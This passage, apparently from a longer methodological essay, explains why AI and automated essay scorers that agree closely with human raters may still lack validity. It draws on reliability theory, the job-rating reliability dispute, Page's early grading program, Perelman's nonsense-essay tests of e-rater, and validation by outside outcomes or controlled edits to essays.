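With two teachers per essay, as in the collections Uto studied, the estimated ceiling is 0.82. The AI that scores only quality has a correlation of 0.52 with the mean of the two teachers' scores, which is also below the 0.58 expected of a third teacher. Uto's warning is right about this AI, but an AI that had learned to reward both quality and neatness would reach 0.82.

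Software trained on teachers' marks usually moves toward the second kind of AI, because the average marks it learns include the extra marks for neatness. But if the teachers marked handwritten pages and the software received typed copies, it would have no information about neatness, and would reach only 0.52 even if it learned everything else about the marks.

Uto's ideal AI predicts the true score, which is the average over the whole population of raters, so it would reproduce a bias that the whole population shares. The warning applies more directly to biases that only the raters of a particular essay share. For example, two teachers who discussed an essay before marking it might share a bias that an AI predicting the population's average couldn't reproduce.

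### Two standards and no random error

The second assumption is that differences between raters are random. Suppose a large pool of people rates chatbot answers. Half score only style, the other half score only accuracy, and nobody makes careless mistakes. Style and accuracy are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

Two raters from the same group always give the same score, so they correlate at 1, while two from different groups correlate at 0. A random pair from a large pool is equally likely to be of either kind, so human-human agreement averages 0.50.

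An AI that scores each answer by averaging the answer's style and accuracy has a covariance of 0.5 with a style rater, because half of its score is style. Its scores have a variance of (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.71. Its correlation with a style rater is therefore 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71, and its correlation with an accuracy rater is the same. The correlations of 0.50 between people and 0.71 between the AI and each person are the same as those for two noisy teachers and a perfect AI.

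They match because the basic model fits this pool on average. An answer's true score is the average over all raters, which is half style and half accuracy. A style rater's "error" is then half the difference between style and accuracy. It has a variance of 0.5 and is uncorrelated with the true score. Two raters' errors are identical if they belong to the same group and opposite if they don't, so the correlation between errors is zero over all pairs. An analyst who had only one pair of scores for each answer, without the raters' names, would conclude that half the variance in the ratings was random error, although none of it was.

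The AI applies neither group's standard. If an answer is well written but wrong, style raters might give it 5 and accuracy raters 1. The AI gives it 3, which no rater would, and it also gives 3 to an answer that is clumsily written but right. A hospital that needs accurate answers would do better with any accuracy rater, whose scores follow accuracy perfectly, than with this AI, whose scores correlate with accuracy at 0.71. Yet the accuracy rater's average agreement with other people is only 0.50. A company that cares equally about style and accuracy should prefer the AI, because its scores weight the two equally.

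An AI can also exceed the reliability ceiling when raters have lasting standards. An AI that scores only style correlates at 1 with style raters, well above the ceiling of √0.50. The ceiling assumes that raters differ through random error, which no AI can predict, but an AI can learn a person's lasting preferences. So if an AI trained on one rater's scores agrees with that rater more than the ceiling allows, it may have learned that rater's standard.

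When raters fall into two distinct groups, you can see them in the correlations between named raters, because every pair correlates at either 1 or 0. But each rater might instead have a personal standard, such as a dislike of bullet points or a fondness for jokes. If these preferences are unrelated to each other and make up half the variance in the scores, every pair correlates at 0.50, just as it would if that half were random error.

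### Asking the same person twice

Private standards and random error have different effects when people rate the same items again. If the two noisy teachers marked their essays a second time, after forgetting the first marks, they would make new random errors, and each teacher's two sets of marks would correlate at only 0.50. For raters with lasting standards and no random error, the two sets would correlate at 1.

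| Source of the disagreement | Two raters, on average | One rater on two occasions | True-score AI with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Random error, with a shared error hidden in the consensus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two lasting standards | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Repeated ratings can't reveal an error that raters share, because teachers who reward neat handwriting the first time will reward it again. Good repeated ratings are also hard to collect. Raters who remember their first scores will seem more consistent than they are, but their standards may change if too much time passes between ratings.

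Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to use repeated ratings when the ratings are labels. They call the label that a person would give most often, if that person could label an item many times without remembering, the person's primary label. Any other label from that person counts as a slip. For yes/no labels, the method has four steps:

1. Measure how often people contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. Many crowdsourcing projects already have this information, because they repeat some questions to check that people are paying attention.
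2. Work out the chance p that a single label is a slip. Two labels from one person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction, r, is 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Remove the expected slips from each item's labels. If a share s of people answered yes, the corrected share is (s − p) / (1 − 2p), or zero if that is negative.
4. Draw new labels at random according to the corrected shares, and score the classifier against each of them separately.

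Suppose people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, so p is 0.10. If 40% of people call a comment harassment, the corrected share is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%, so almost all of the disagreement is lasting. If only 10% call it harassment, the corrected share is zero, and the method treats everyone as agreeing about the comment.

People rarely label the same item often enough to estimate a separate p for each person and item. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool repeated labels from items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The pooled estimate assigns careful and careless people the same chance of a slip.

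They applied the method to a well-known collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Developers had reported that classifiers scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). Gordon and colleagues tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would score a perfect 1 against majority labels, but it scored 0.73 against people's primary labels. If people had disagreed only because of slips, removing the slips would have left the score close to 1. The method changed scores very little on tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

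For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues suggest estimating slips with a program like those that recommend films. It predicts each person's labels from the labels of people with similar habits, and its wrong predictions count as slips. On the toxicity data, this gave an average slip rate of 0.163, compared with 0.122 from repeated labels. The rate was 0.222 when they tested the program on labels it hadn't seen. The method is weakest when someone holds a stable opinion that no group shares, because it counts that opinion as a slip. Repeated ratings are therefore safer evidence for telling private standards from slips.

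The corrected score estimates how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. That is a sensible goal for toxicity, where people disagree largely about what is acceptable, but a poor one when an item has a right answer, because the method does not remove mistakes that most people make consistently.

### Dividing the variance with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends classical test theory by splitting the variance of ratings into several sources instead of two. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. If several teachers each mark the same essays twice, the variance of their marks has four main parts:

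- differences between essays in the average mark they get, which is the true-score variance;
- differences in severity between teachers, which affect all essays equally;
- lasting disagreements about particular essays, such as those between people who value style and people who value accuracy;
- random error, which changes from one occasion to the next.

If each teacher marks each essay only once, an analyst can't separate the third part from the fourth. A fuller analysis also includes the effects of occasion, such as a day when everyone marks harshly.

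Suppose the four parts are 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Two teachers would agree only about the first part, so their marks correlate at 0.50. The same teacher marking on another day would also repeat the lasting disagreements, so the two sets of marks correlate at 0.80. Both figures are reliabilities. A pupil who wants to know whether a different teacher would have given the same mark needs the 0.50, while a researcher studying how one teacher's marking responds to new instructions needs the 0.80.

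The split also implies that adding one mark from a second teacher improves reliability more than any number of repeat marks from the first. Averaging many marks of each essay from one teacher removes that teacher's random error but keeps their lasting preferences, so the average's reliability as a guide to the consensus can't exceed 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63. Averaging one mark from each of two teachers raises reliability from 0.50 for a single mark to 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67.

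Generalizability theory can't distinguish an error that all raters share from a real difference between essays. It can isolate an error that only one group makes, if the study includes raters from another group. For example, teachers at a school that ignores handwriting would consistently disagree with the other raters about neat essays. The analysis requires a record of who rated each essay.

The analyst also has to decide which parts count as error, and the mathematics can't make that decision.

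### The dispute over job-performance ratings

Psychologists who study work have argued about this decision for decades. Companies ask supervisors to rate employees, and researchers use the ratings to test hiring methods. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlated at 0.52 on average. Many researchers treat this figure as ρ1 and correct for attenuation by dividing each correlation with the ratings by √0.52, or 0.72, which makes it 39% larger.

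Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, rejected this practice. Their best argument is that supervisors can disagree because they know different things. One may see an employee deal with clients while another sees the same person manage deliveries, and the employee may be good at only one. Supervisors also differ in their position, their relationship with the employee and their political motives. These differences are systematic, so Murphy and DeShon deny that they are random measurement error. They add that a correlation between raters can overestimate or underestimate reliability. Shared errors could raise the correlation, and real differences in what raters know could lower it.

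Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* that this confuses validity with reliability. Whether the supervisors' common view reflects real performance is a question of validity. A correlation between raters measures reliability, which concerns how far ratings depend on who gives them. The three authors also argued that classical test theory can deal with more than momentary slips, and that the correlation between raters takes account of four kinds of error: leniency, momentary slips, changes in mood, and the tendency of a general impression to colour every rating.

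Schmidt and colleagues' strongest point against Murphy and DeShon is that systematic influences affect almost every psychological measure, so if these influences rule out the usual models for job ratings, they rule them out elsewhere too. Schmidt and colleagues call this result "nihilistic" because it would leave psychologists without any suitable model of measurement. In *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon answered that they were offering a more realistic model, generalizability theory. They rejected the older approach of treating raters as interchangeable versions of one test, and argued that a model should reflect how people produce their ratings.

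Each side is right about one of the two examples above. When all teachers reward neat handwriting, 0.50 is the correct reliability and the problem is validity, as Schmidt and colleagues would say. When half the raters score style and half score accuracy, 0.50 correctly describes how well one rater can substitute for another, but the rest of the variance is not random error, as Murphy and DeShon would say.

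### What later research found

Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, defend the reliability estimate of 0.52 on practical grounds. They argue that a company chooses its hiring methods for its own benefit, not one supervisor's, so it should predict what its supervisors' ratings have in common. They calculate that this common part makes up 52% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings, 68% in the average of two and 76% in the average of three. The argument is convincing when supervisors are interchangeable, but weaker when only one of them sees an important part of the job.

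Shen and colleagues also give 0.72 as the reliability ceiling for predicting one supervisor's ratings, but a hiring test could exceed that ceiling by picking up the supervisor's lasting preferences, such as a preference for talkative employees.

There is good evidence that at least some of the disagreement isn't momentary. In every case the 1996 analysis examined, ratings were more consistent within one rater than between raters. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, also describe research by Burke and others on jobs in fields such as healthcare and workplace safety. Two raters in these fields usually assess the same person at the same time and in the same setting, and their reliability is provisionally around 0.80. The gap between 0.80 and 0.52 suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they see different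 work, but the whole gap can't be attributed to this because the jobs and rating methods also differ.

Jackson and colleagues used generalizability theory to estimate how much reliability depends on whether rater effects count as error. They analysed supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 managers at other British companies. In the first group, differences between managers accounted for about half the variance in overall scores, and rater effects for almost all the rest. When they counted all rater effects as error, reliability was 0.50, close to the traditional figure.

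They then treated part of the rater effects as real knowledge about the managers. They estimated the size of that part from two studies of assessment centres, where candidates do several work exercises. In those studies, 34% to 38% of the variance in ratings came from differences in candidates' performance across exercises. Applying these percentages to the rater effects raised reliability from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in the first group and from 0.49 to as much as 0.66 in the second.

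Jackson and colleagues present these as theoretical estimates and call the percentages conservative. The percentages may still be too high, because the rater effects they divided up included leniency, and rating everyone highly shows no special knowledge of anyone. The data also had no repeated ratings, so a supervisor's mood on the day could have affected all of a manager's scores and looked like a lasting opinion. Jackson and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, that what supervisors agree on may partly reflect things other than performance.

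Researchers have also disagreed about whether supervisors, colleagues and other groups apply different standards. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones wrote in 2005 that research had "disconfirmed" such differences. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues argued in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all* (2010) that earlier studies had missed the differences because they used unsuitable statistical models. An earlier analysis of Jackson and colleagues' data included ratings from all these groups and gave a reliability of at least 0.81. Jackson and colleagues attribute the higher figure to differences between the groups.

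The 0.52 now looks too low as a general figure. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It advises researchers to use a figure for the particular job or company instead of one overall average. If a hiring test correlates at 0.37 with supervisors' ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.51 with the old figure and 0.46 with the new one. But the new figure is still a correlation between raters, so it doesn't show whether their differences are errors.

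Murphy and DeShon's point that supervisors see different parts of a job applies less to people who grade essays or chatbot answers, because these graders usually see the same text. They can still differ in what they know and what they value. If one of three reviewers finds a fatal flaw in a proof, that reviewer's score will be far below the panel mean and would be just as low a month later. Researchers who use agreement between humans as the measure of the ratings' reliability count most of that difference as error, and an AI that missed the flaw would agree better with the other two reviewers.

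## Why closer agreement does not establish validity

In a study of agreement, an AI that overlooks a fatal flaw in a proof can look like a better reviewer than the person who finds it. The reasoning that leads to this mistake seems sound at first:

1. The AI agrees with individual raters more than they agree with each other.
2. It is therefore closer to their consensus than one rater is.
3. The consensus reflects quality.
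4. The AI therefore judges quality better than one rater does.

Step 1 can be false if a study compares the AI with the panel's average score but compares the raters with each other. Step 2 can be false if the AI shares errors with the raters in the study. Step 3 is only partly true if the raters share an error, such as rewarding neat handwriting. Even if the AI is closer to the consensus and the consensus is a fairly good guide to quality, step 4 doesn't follow.

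Suppose you live one mile from the station, and the station is two miles from the school. You could live anywhere from one to three miles from the school, depending on which side of the station you live. A friend who lives a mile and a half from the station could live closer to the school than you do. In the same way, an AI can be closer to the consensus than a human rater is and still be further from real quality.

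### The range of possible validity

Correlations have similar limits. Let q again be the AI's correlation with the consensus, and let v be the consensus's correlation with real quality. After rescaling everything to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, we can split both the AI's scores and real quality into a part that follows the consensus and a remainder:

AI's score = q × consensus + √(1 − q²) × U

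real quality = v × consensus + √(1 − v²) × W

U is the AI's departure from the consensus, and W is the part of quality that the consensus misses. Neither is correlated with the consensus, so the AI's correlation with quality is:

q × v + √((1 − q²)(1 − v²)) × (correlation between U and W)

The correlation between U and W can be anything from −1 to 1, so the AI's validity lies within √((1 − q²)(1 − v²)) of q × v.

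In the example of teachers who reward neat handwriting, suppose instead that quality accounts for 60% of the variance in true scores and neatness for 40%. The consensus then correlates with quality at √0.60, or 0.77. An AI with a q of 0.90 could have a validity anywhere from 0.42 to 0.97 (0.697 ± 0.276). A single teacher with a reliability of 0.50 has a validity of 0.77 × 0.71 = 0.55, so the AI could be much better than the teacher or clearly worse.

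| Grader | With the consensus | With one teacher | With real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another teacher | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| AI that gives neatness about twice the weight of quality | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| AI that gives quality about four times the weight of neatness | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Both AIs agree with each teacher equally well, and far more than the teachers agree with each other. Collecting more marks from these teachers wouldn't help a school tell the AIs apart.

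If q is high enough, the AI must be more valid than a teacher, no matter how it departs from the consensus. The next table gives the q needed when teachers have a reliability of 0.50.

| Consensus's correlation with quality (v) | One teacher's validity | q needed to guarantee a better AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

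Agreeing more closely than the teachers do guarantees that the AI is more valid only in the top row, where the consensus is perfectly valid. The AI from the opening example has a q of 0.80, so its advantage is guaranteed only if v, the consensus's correlation with quality, is at least about 0.99. If v is 0.77, the AI's validity could be anything from 0.24 to almost 1.

These limits describe what is possible, and the extremes are probably rare. If the AI's departures from the consensus are unrelated to what the consensus misses, its validity is q × v. For the AI in the opening example, that is 0.62, higher than the teacher's 0.55. The four-step argument therefore works if U and W are unrelated. It can fail if the AI relies more heavily than people do on cues that are easy to measure but only loosely connected to quality.

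### A timing formula and the logic of a speech

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, the earlier study of spoken English with about 80 raters, contains a good example of such cues. This 2026 preprint, by a single author at a company, uses 140 short speeches from a public archive. The speeches come from role-plays about part-time jobs, and the raters scored each one from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency and logicality. The study scored 130 of the speeches automatically, leaving out four by native English speakers and six with no available audio.

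One of its scorers is a simple formula that averages five measurements:

- the share of time the speaker is silent;
- the average number of words between pauses;
- the number of words per second, including pauses;
- the rate of long pauses;
- how confident a speech recogniser is about the words it hears.

The author decided in advance whether each measurement should raise or lower the score, and did not fit any part of the formula to the human ratings. The formula does not use the meaning of the words, yet its scores correlated with the panel's average scores on every criterion.

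| Criterion | Formula's correlation with the panel | The same, with overall score held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Logicality | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| Purposefulness | 0.68 | −0.21 |
| Sophistication | 0.68 | −0.30 |

The average single rater's scores correlated with the panel's at 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion. By this comparison, a formula based mostly on pauses and speed was closer to the panel's consensus about logic than the average trained rater, who had listened to the argument.

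The comparison depends on whether we use the average or the median human rater. For fluency, the raters' average correlation was 0.62 but their median was 0.73, which suggests that a few poor raters lowered the average. The preprint gives a median only for fluency. If the median for logicality is similar, the formula does slightly worse than a typical rater, but still well for a scorer that ignores meaning.

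It can do this because the panel's scores on different criteria rise and fall together. People who speak English well tend to pause less and argue more clearly. Raters may also let a fluent delivery improve their opinion of the argument. The data can't separate these explanations.

The last column compares speakers with the same overall score. Among them, those with better timing scored slightly lower for logicality, though with 130 speeches the usual 95% interval for the correlation of −0.17 just reaches zero. The less fluent of two speakers with the same overall score is probably better at something else, which pushes the correlation below zero even if fluency doesn't harm logic. Still, the result suggests that the formula predicts logicality only through a speaker's general level. It would give a high score to a learner who smoothly recited unrelated sentences.

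### Proxes and trins

Computer essay scoring had this problem from the start, when Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page calls the qualities that readers care about "trins" (intrinsic variables) and the things a computer can count "proxes", because they approximate the trins. For example, aptness of word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it.

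The program counted 30 proxes in 272 high-school essays, and a regression weighted them to predict the average mark from at least four teachers. Longer words and more commas went with higher marks, and more apostrophes with lower ones. The weighted sum correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.71.

Page then fitted the weights on half of the essays and had the computer grade the other half. He printed its correlations with four human judges in a table headed "Which one is the computer?", which labelled the five judges only A to E. Judge E correlated with the other four at 0.57 on average, and those four correlated with each other at 0.51. If E was the computer, a program that counted commas and letters agreed with teachers more than they agreed with each other.

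In 1966, eight teachers scored each of 256 essays on five traits, including creativity. The program's correlation with the teachers' combined score for creativity was 0.66, after an adjustment for the number of proxes. Correcting for the teachers' random error raised this to 0.78, higher than the 0.69 for mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation. Critics had said that a computer might manage mechanics but never originality. Page concluded that the computer's apparent difficulty with creativity came from the limitations of the human scores.

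The eight teachers' combined creativity score had a reported reliability of 0.72, so by the Spearman-Brown formula one teacher's score has a reliability of about 0.24. Two teachers would then correlate at 0.24, and the program would correlate with a teacher at 0.78 × √0.24 = 0.38. The program was therefore much closer to the teachers' consensus on creativity than any one teacher was. But none of the features it counted, such as commas, was creativity, and correcting for attenuation does not make those counts a measure of originality.

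Page claimed that his program had reached its goal, provided that expert ratings of high-school essays "may be regarded as an acceptable goal". He still defended this approach almost thirty years later, when Education Week (1995) reported on a trial of his newer software with 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam and quoted him as saying that "the proxes do a good job" of measuring the trins.

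### High marks for nonsense

Les Perelman of MIT, the best-known critic of this method, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that a proxy can be associated with a quality and still be independent of it. For example, a house full of books probably belongs to someone well read, but anyone can buy books by the metre. Similarly, students can learn long, rare words without becoming better writers.

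To show this, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that takes up to three keywords and generates pages of grammatical-looking nonsense. He submitted 38 of its essays to a practice website for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The site scored essays with e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Every essay scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

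Essay length also helps explain how such a program can agree with people. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) summarises Chodorow and Burstein's ETS study of English-language exams. The program gave exactly the same score as a human rater 53% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 56% of the time. But after the researchers accounted for length, the program's other measures explained only 14% of the variance in human scores.

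Nonsense essays are an extreme test and don't show how well e-rater ranks essays by students who are trying to make sense. In 2018, ETS researchers also reported a way to detect Perelman's essays. Perelman replies that no student could have used his generator in an exam room, but that students can pad their essays and memorise impressive words, and that coaching companies teach them to. This is a strong point because a proxy that predicts quality well among students who ignore it can stop doing so once students know how the scores work and try to raise it.

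Haswell and colleagues also describe a smaller test, in which a newspaper reporter wrote two essays for e-rater. One was his best effort, and the other combined long paragraphs and bureaucratic vocabulary with nonsense about a shoe-eating television personality. E-rater gave the serious essay 5 out of 6 and the nonsense 6, while an English teacher gave them 6+ and 1. Two essays are too few to establish e-rater's average accuracy, but they show that the teacher and the program applied different standards.

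### Differences between groups of test-takers

An AI can also be wrong about particular groups of people while agreeing well with raters overall. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali first published their research in 2012 and summarised it in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014). They found that e-rater and human raters gave most groups of GRE test-takers almost identical average scores. But e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did, though not essays from Taiwan.

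Perelman reports that the gap on one type of GRE essay was more than half a point, or 0.60 standard deviations, and that African American test-takers got lower scores from e-rater than from human raters. The researchers themselves wrote that the differences between groups were generally not large but big enough that testers should not ignore them.

A gap of this size can have almost no effect on an overall correlation. Suppose an AI's scores would correlate at 0.80 with human scores, but the AI scores 5% of test-takers 0.60 standard deviations too high. If these people's human scores are otherwise typical, the correlation falls only to 0.79.

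The gap may arise because coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages. Human raters may recognise a memorised passage as slightly off topic and mark it down, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure. In a follow-up, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014) found that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content. If these explanations are right, the human scores are the better guide to quality where the two differ, and e-rater's scores are less valid for departing from them.

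The direction of such a bias depends on the scorer. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater's scores on a different exam, the TOEFL, were too high for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. When ETS researchers later had ChatGPT grade essays, it was biased against Asian Americans. Comparing scores by group shows whether the AI and the raters differ, but other evidence is needed to decide which is wrong. ETS notes that human raters also make errors that systematically bias scores.

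### When the AI may still be the better judge

A poor proxy for quality can still be more valid than a single human rater, because random error limits the rater's validity too. If a rater's disagreements with colleagues are random, the correlation between the rater's scores and quality can't exceed √ρ1. That limit is 0.71 for the teachers and 0.30 for the law students. An AI with a validity of 0.40 would be a poor judge of legal analysis but better than one of the students.

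Goldberg's formulas came slightly closer to patients' diagnoses than the psychologists they imitated. ETS makes a related claim about essays, that a machine can sometimes predict someone's future performance on a human-scored essay test as well as a human can. But the outcome being predicted in that case is another set of human marks. If markers reward length on both occasions, a program that counts words will predict the later marks well for the wrong reason.

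Consistency helps only if the AI is consistent about something relevant. In Tiwari's study, which used a 100-point scale, the more consistent of the two models scored answers an average of 23 points higher than people did.

The limit of √ρ1 also holds only when raters' errors are random. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a proof that the others missed will disagree with them, but their scores can still follow quality very closely. The right limit for that reviewer comes from how consistently they score the same items twice.

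Some qualities have no standard beyond people's opinions. If a company wants to know which of two replies its users prefer, or which jokes they find funny, the average user's opinion is the answer. Then v is 1, and the AI's correlation with the consensus is its validity. If an AI agrees with users more than they agree with each other, and doesn't share errors with the users in the study, it is a better judge than individual users of what users in general prefer.

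When a company wants to measure people's preferences, agreement with raters can establish validity only if the raters come from the population that matters. A panel of graduate students can't show what teenagers find funny. The company must also want to know what people prefer at the moment of rating, since a user may prefer a confident answer on first reading and regret that preference after following the advice.

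Essays are an intermediate case. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, describes writing as a transfer of information, feelings and opinions from one mind to another. On that view, readers' reactions are part of what makes an essay good, so the consensus of careful readers deserves considerable weight. But it matters that they react to what the writer means, and a hurried marker who gives an essay a high score for being long is not doing that.

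### Two accounts of validity

Critics and developers of automated essay scoring agree that matching human marks is not enough to establish validity. Perelman writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that supporters first justified the software by its agreement with human marks, and that this proved insufficient. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) studied e-rater for ETS. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, they treat agreement as one part of the case for validity and consider the scores' relationships with other measures of writing ability critical. The other evidence needed depends on how validity is defined.

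Under the strict definition in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A high correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. The timing formula for speeches is a plausible measure of fluency on this definition, because hesitant speech contains pauses, and pauses lower the score. It isn't a measure of logicality, because a speaker could rearrange an argument into nonsense, keep the same rhythm, and get almost the same score. This difference is hard to see in the formula's correlations with the two criteria, which are 0.77 and 0.69.

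Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), asks whether the evidence supports what people claim about the scores and do with them. He treats this as a chain of inferences. For an essay exam, the chain would run as follows:

1. The mark follows the marking rules correctly.
2. Other raters and other essay questions would have given a similar result.
3. The result reflects how well the student writes outside the exam.
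4. Decisions based on the result, such as admitting the student, do more good than harm.

Agreement with raters mainly provides evidence about the first inference and the part of the second that concerns other raters. It provides very little evidence about the third and fourth.

The two accounts can disagree about a proxy. An employer who only wants to predict who will do well may accept a score based on word length, and on Kane's account that use could be valid if the evidence supports it. Borsboom and colleagues would call the score a predictor rather than a measure. The distinction matters when people can learn what raises their scores, because a score that depends on real skill is harder to raise without improving the skill.

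Anyone evaluating a scoring program has to say which quality its scores should reflect. Perelman criticises a widely reported 2012 study by Shermis and Hamner for not doing this. The study tested nine commercial scoring programs on the ASAP essays and concluded that they scored similarly to people. But in four of ASAP's eight sets, the human raters had scored how well students understood a text, not how well they wrote. One question asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there. Perelman thinks he could score such answers well with a program that counts key phrases. That program might be a reasonable test of reading, but its agreement with the raters would not be evidence that it can judge writing.

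### Outside outcomes

The most direct way to compare an AI with a human rater is to test which better predicts something the raters didn't decide. Powers and colleagues did this with about 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 US colleges and universities, who each wrote two essays. The outside evidence included samples of the students' coursework writing and their own views of their writing. Scores from one human rater combined with e-rater correlated with this evidence almost as well as those from two human raters. This supports using e-rater as a second rater, but it doesn't test e-rater alone or show the superiority that high agreement might suggest.

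Comparing scores with outcomes can also reveal scoring problems that affect particular groups. Perelman describes research in which scores from Criterion, a classroom version of e-rater, accurately predicted course grades for every group of students except African Americans.

In hiring, the outcome is performance at work. Liff and colleagues developed software that scores recorded job interviews (*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, 2024). Its scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competencies, but at only 0.24 with job performance in samples from five organisations.

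The software could still be useful despite the lower figure, because performance is hard to predict and hard to measure. If the performance measures had a reliability of 0.65, the recent average for supervisors' ratings, correcting for their error would raise the figure from 0.24 to 0.30. To tell whether the software is worse than an interviewer, an employer would also need to know how well interviewers' own ratings predict the same people's performance.

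The example does show how little the employer could have learned from the agreement figure alone. The formula for the range of validity works for any three sets of scores. If the human ratings correlated with performance at 0.30, then with an agreement of 0.66 the software's correlation with performance could be anything from −0.52 to 0.91. The employer could establish that the software was useful only by comparing its scores with performance.

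Outcomes also have weaknesses. A supervisor's ratings may favor talkative employees, just as an interviewer's do, and so repeat the interviewer's error. Outcomes take time to observe, and rejected candidates usually have no job performance to measure.

### Known answers

Researchers can avoid human ratings by building items whose correct scores they know. Zhu did this to test an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu built 210 answers from random selections of these points, often replacing a missing point with a sentence about something closely related. Zhu therefore knew which points were missing from each answer without anyone having to rate it.

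The judge's output was usable for 180 of the answers. Its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.921, which most researchers would report as excellent. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing, while rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all of its 85 errors therefore favoured the students, and it overmarked answers by an average of about half a point out of ten. With a pass mark of six points, it made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 10% of the answers.

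Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which points to rewrite. A comparison with human raters might have hidden this pattern if the related sentences had misled the raters too.

Constructed answers are tidier than real ones, so the judge might make different mistakes on a real student's confused explanation. The method also works only for qualities that someone can deliberately build into an answer, which is easy when the quality is including a scientific fact but hard when it is elegance or originality.

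### Controlled changes to items

When nobody knows the right score, researchers can change one feature of an item and see whether the score changes as it should. The score should stay the same if the feature is irrelevant and fall if something important is damaged. The US National Council of Teachers of English describes an early experiment of this general kind from 2001. ETS researchers invited writing specialists, linguists and computing experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved, and human readers scored the same essays.

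The school in the opening example could run a simpler version by having someone copy out 50 essays twice, once neatly and once untidily, and giving each version to different teachers and to the AI. Because the words are identical, any average difference between the versions comes from the handwriting. If the teachers give the neat copies half a point more and the AI gives them a full point more, the AI exaggerates the teachers' error, however well it agrees with them. If neatness doesn't affect the AI's scores, some of its disagreement with the teachers comes from avoiding their error.

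An AI that gave every essay the same mark would pass the handwriting test, so the school should also damage the essays in ways that matter, for example by swapping the evidence for two claims or by replacing a conclusion with one that contradicts the argument. These changes should keep each essay's length and vocabulary the same. The marks will then fall if the AI follows the argument, but barely change if it relies on length and vocabulary.
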